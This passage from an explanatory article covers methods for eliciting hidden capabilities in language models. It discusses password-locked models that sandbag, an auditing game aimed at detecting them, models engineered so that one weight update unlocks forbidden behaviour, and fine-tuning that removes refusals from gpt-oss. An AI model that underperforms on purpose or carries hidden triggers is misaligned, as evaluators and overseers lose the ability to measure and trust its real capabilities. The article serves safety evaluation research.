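The next step is to put worked examples in the prompt. If they bring the score up to the passing level, anyone who can type a prompt can recover the capability. But a prompt can also supply the missing ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues use French translation as an example. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of whether it knows the words, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A dictionary may still be a practical way to recover the capability, in which case it should be counted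 as part of what recovery requires.

Repeated sampling can find an ability that the model rarely uses, but it can also count lucky guesses as successes, as the pass@k studies showed. This step is therefore informative only for tasks where a wrong answer seldom passes the check, such as writing code that must pass many tests.

Small gains from prompting are weak evidence of a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. It tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, but one of the two improved less than some of the harmless models, which sometimes improved after prompts unrelated to the task.

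After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It put a 95% probability on another model having hidden abilities, but that model was a small Llama with extra layers that did nothing. The testers had expected all five models to be stronger than that Llama, so ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

### Training on more and more data

If prompting fails, the tester trains new adapters on the base model, starting with one example and few parameters, then increasing both. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the parameter count at which the score rises may help distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. Excess description length is a similar measure for data. The tester tries several learning rates at each size, because a bad choice can make a latent ability look absent.

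In the second round of the auditing game, the testers could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration, written by a stronger model, restored the full performance of both models with hidden abilities, though the researchers checked this for one of them only after the game. Training the models not to refuse requests did not restore any of this performance. Training on a different task restored it when a model underperformed on many tasks, but not when it underperformed on only one.

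A single demonstration also raised some harmless models' scores by 10 points. At noughts and crosses, it brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always responded in the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had just been shown. On a set of computer-security puzzles, one of the models with a hidden ability gained about 35 points, but its password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from unlocking that ability.

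Some of these gains may also be too high because the testers trained for many passes and kept the version with the best test score. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of ten independent scores would be about 8 points too high on average, even if training had changed nothing. Scores from successive versions of one model are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

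An early jump in score can also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. If the model scores 65% before training and 68% afterwards when format is ignored, training has taught it little besides the format.

### Checking the methods on known hidden abilities

When every method fails to elicit an ability, the ability may be missing or the methods may be too weak. Models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password help to separate these explanations. Testers can measure such a model's score with the password, so a method that can't reach that score without the password has failed to recover the full ability.

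Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in 2024 with models locked on programming, mathematics, MMLU's multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a long answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

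Some attempts to recover the password-locked models' abilities failed even though the abilities were there. When the models had to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never reached the score with the password, with any number of examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left much of the hidden ability unused. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was hardly anything to reward. Someone who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

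*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a second kind that Hofstätter and colleagues designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not recover it in either. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind. Combining methods seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

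In their results, prompting appears to work better on multiple-choice questions than on code, while the 2024 study needed far more fine-tuning examples for multiple-choice questions than for code. Perhaps a prompt only has to change which letter the model picks on a multiple-choice question, but has to guide hundreds of tokens when the model writes code. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models. Either way, a method's success on one type of task is a poor guide to its success on another.

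A suitable direction may exist even when steering fails. Gröger and colleagues found that standard methods for building steering vectors without training often miss directions that training can find.

Planted abilities may be unusually easy to recover, since the researchers had recently trained the model to use them whenever the password appeared. In a small experiment with simple functions on numbers, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Abilities that pretraining left unused by accident could be even harder to recover.

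### Reading a recovery curve

As in the relearning experiments, a fast recovery means little without a control that lacks the capability. A suitable control is a model of the same design whose pretraining left out the relevant material. An untouched copy of the base model can't serve as this control because it is identical to the model with its adapter detached.

*Deep Ignorance* and other studies have produced models pretrained with the relevant data filtered out, but training one for every test of a large model would be too expensive. A cheaper substitute is to teach the same base model an invented task of similar difficulty, although it is hard to confirm that the difficulty is similar.

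The numbers in this table are invented. They are the scores of a detached base model on 500 new bookkeeping problems after fine-tuning on different amounts of data, along with two possible results for the control. The passing score is 70%.

| Training examples | Detached base | Control, slow result | Control, fast result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 16 | 55% | 5% | 51% |
| 64 | 72% | 9% | 70% |
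| 256 | 75% | 18% | 74% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 41% | 77% |
| 4,096 | 79% | 71% | 78% |

Suppose the control needs 4,096 examples to pass, while the detached base needs only 64. Those 64 examples don't contain enough information to teach bookkeeping to a model that lacks it, so the training must have elicited an ability that was mostly in the base already.

Now suppose the control produces the fast result. Both models pass with 64 examples, and the two-point difference between them is well within chance for a test of 500 questions. The base's curve is the same as before, but the natural reading is now that 64 examples are enough to teach the task. (The other possibility is that the control had the ability after all, for instance because the filter missed some accounting textbooks.)

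Someone who has the 64 examples can recover the capability equally easily in both cases. The difference matters to someone without them, because a good prompt or a few examples of a related task might be enough only if the base model already had the ability.

A recovered capability is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of the capabilities that the filter was meant to prevent. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that they had no unfiltered version to show how much the filter had removed. That paper therefore pretrains protein models of several sizes with different levels of filtering and measures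 how much computation fine-tuning needs to recover the lost capability.

### What tests of inputs and outputs can't rule out

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing, which only gives a model inputs and looks at its outputs, can guarantee how the model will behave after its next weight update. The paper is about unwanted behaviour, such as answering harmful questions or revealing private facts, but the reasoning also applies to capabilities.

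The proof uses the fact that two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, it returns its input unchanged. It also does so with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no set of inputs can distinguish the two versions. But one step of training changes them differently. If the training example says that input 1 should give 0, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, the updates are

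first version: w₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, w₂ = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9
second version: w₁ = 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.99, w₂ = 0.1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.9

For input 1, the first version now returns 0.81 and the second returns about −9.

Bakman and colleagues show that, for almost any update data, someone could choose the weights of a larger network so that one update on that data makes it produce a particular forbidden output. Their proof uses a simplified network with its last linear layer split into two. It assumes a squared-error loss and a single update to those two layers, and it excludes some special cases, such as an update on examples the network already gets exactly right. They believe the result extends to other losses. The proof doesn't show how common such networks are.

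They also trained real language models to change in this way. One version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0 on questions about invented authors whose details it was supposed to withhold. It scored 1, the maximum, after one update on 32 ordinary instructions, none about the authors. In a two-page summary, Bakman and colleagues report that such failures persist over hundreds of update steps.

The same model still scored 0 after an update on GSM8K problems, so fine-tuning on one kind of data can miss what another kind would reveal. The effect also disappeared when the researchers used a much smaller step size. Bakman and colleagues made these models on purpose. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and whether it ever does is an open question.

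Linear probes can test what information a model holds without fine-tuning it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that probes on Evo 2's hidden layers could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Information can therefore remain readable in a model even when developers exclude the most relevant data from its training.

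Probes can also give false alarms. In the auditing game, deception probes correctly identified one of the models that hid abilities, but they also reacted to a harmless model that used too many double negatives.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers who publish a model's weights have a practical reason to run this kind of test, because anyone can fine-tune the model once its weights are public. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished version for biology and for computer security. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

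Most of the training was reinforcement learning. The biology version was trained with a web browser and specialist data, and the security version was trained on 264 hacking puzzles. To limit contamination, the researchers blocked websites with solutions to the puzzles. They also had biologists write a new test based on 52 laboratory procedures that weren't available online.

The biology scores rose substantially with fine-tuning. On a test of long written answers, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser, so much of the improvement evidently came from elicitation. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

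Fine-tuning hardly helped with security, where the original model had never refused. The gain on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Repeated sampling wasn't an efficient substitute either, because the researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them.

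In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned versions were weaker overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but they were about level with it in four outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach that level either, and OpenAI released the weights.

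Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small and their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

METR (2025), an outside organisation, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. One was to report which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 and partly addressed a ninth, a call for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it published neither the thresholds nor its reasons for them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to the limit.

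Public evaluators don't always go this far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to elicit more from the models and says it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly. OpenAI's security results make a slight underestimate plausible, but they come from an older model, and AISI didn't measure the size of the underestimate.

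### What a failed recovery shows

If none of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. That limit applies only to the same kind of questions, prompts and sampling settings. No similar calculation covers prompts nobody has tried or training methods nobody has invented, because the tester can't sample them at random.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities is "just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers elicited them. A useful negative result would therefore read something like "With up to 4,096 examples, adapters up to rank 64, four learning rates and 200 GPU-hours, no run scored above 20%."

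Failure to recover an ability is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same methods have worked elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the base model has the ability. If the methods recover 90% of planted abilities, a failure reduces that chance to 9%. If they recover 30%, a failure reduces it only to 41%. Both figures are probably too low, since planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones.

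When an adapter has been detached, the tester knows that training the same adapter again will restore the capability. If the test fails to elicit the capability, that means only that the tester didn't find an easier method.
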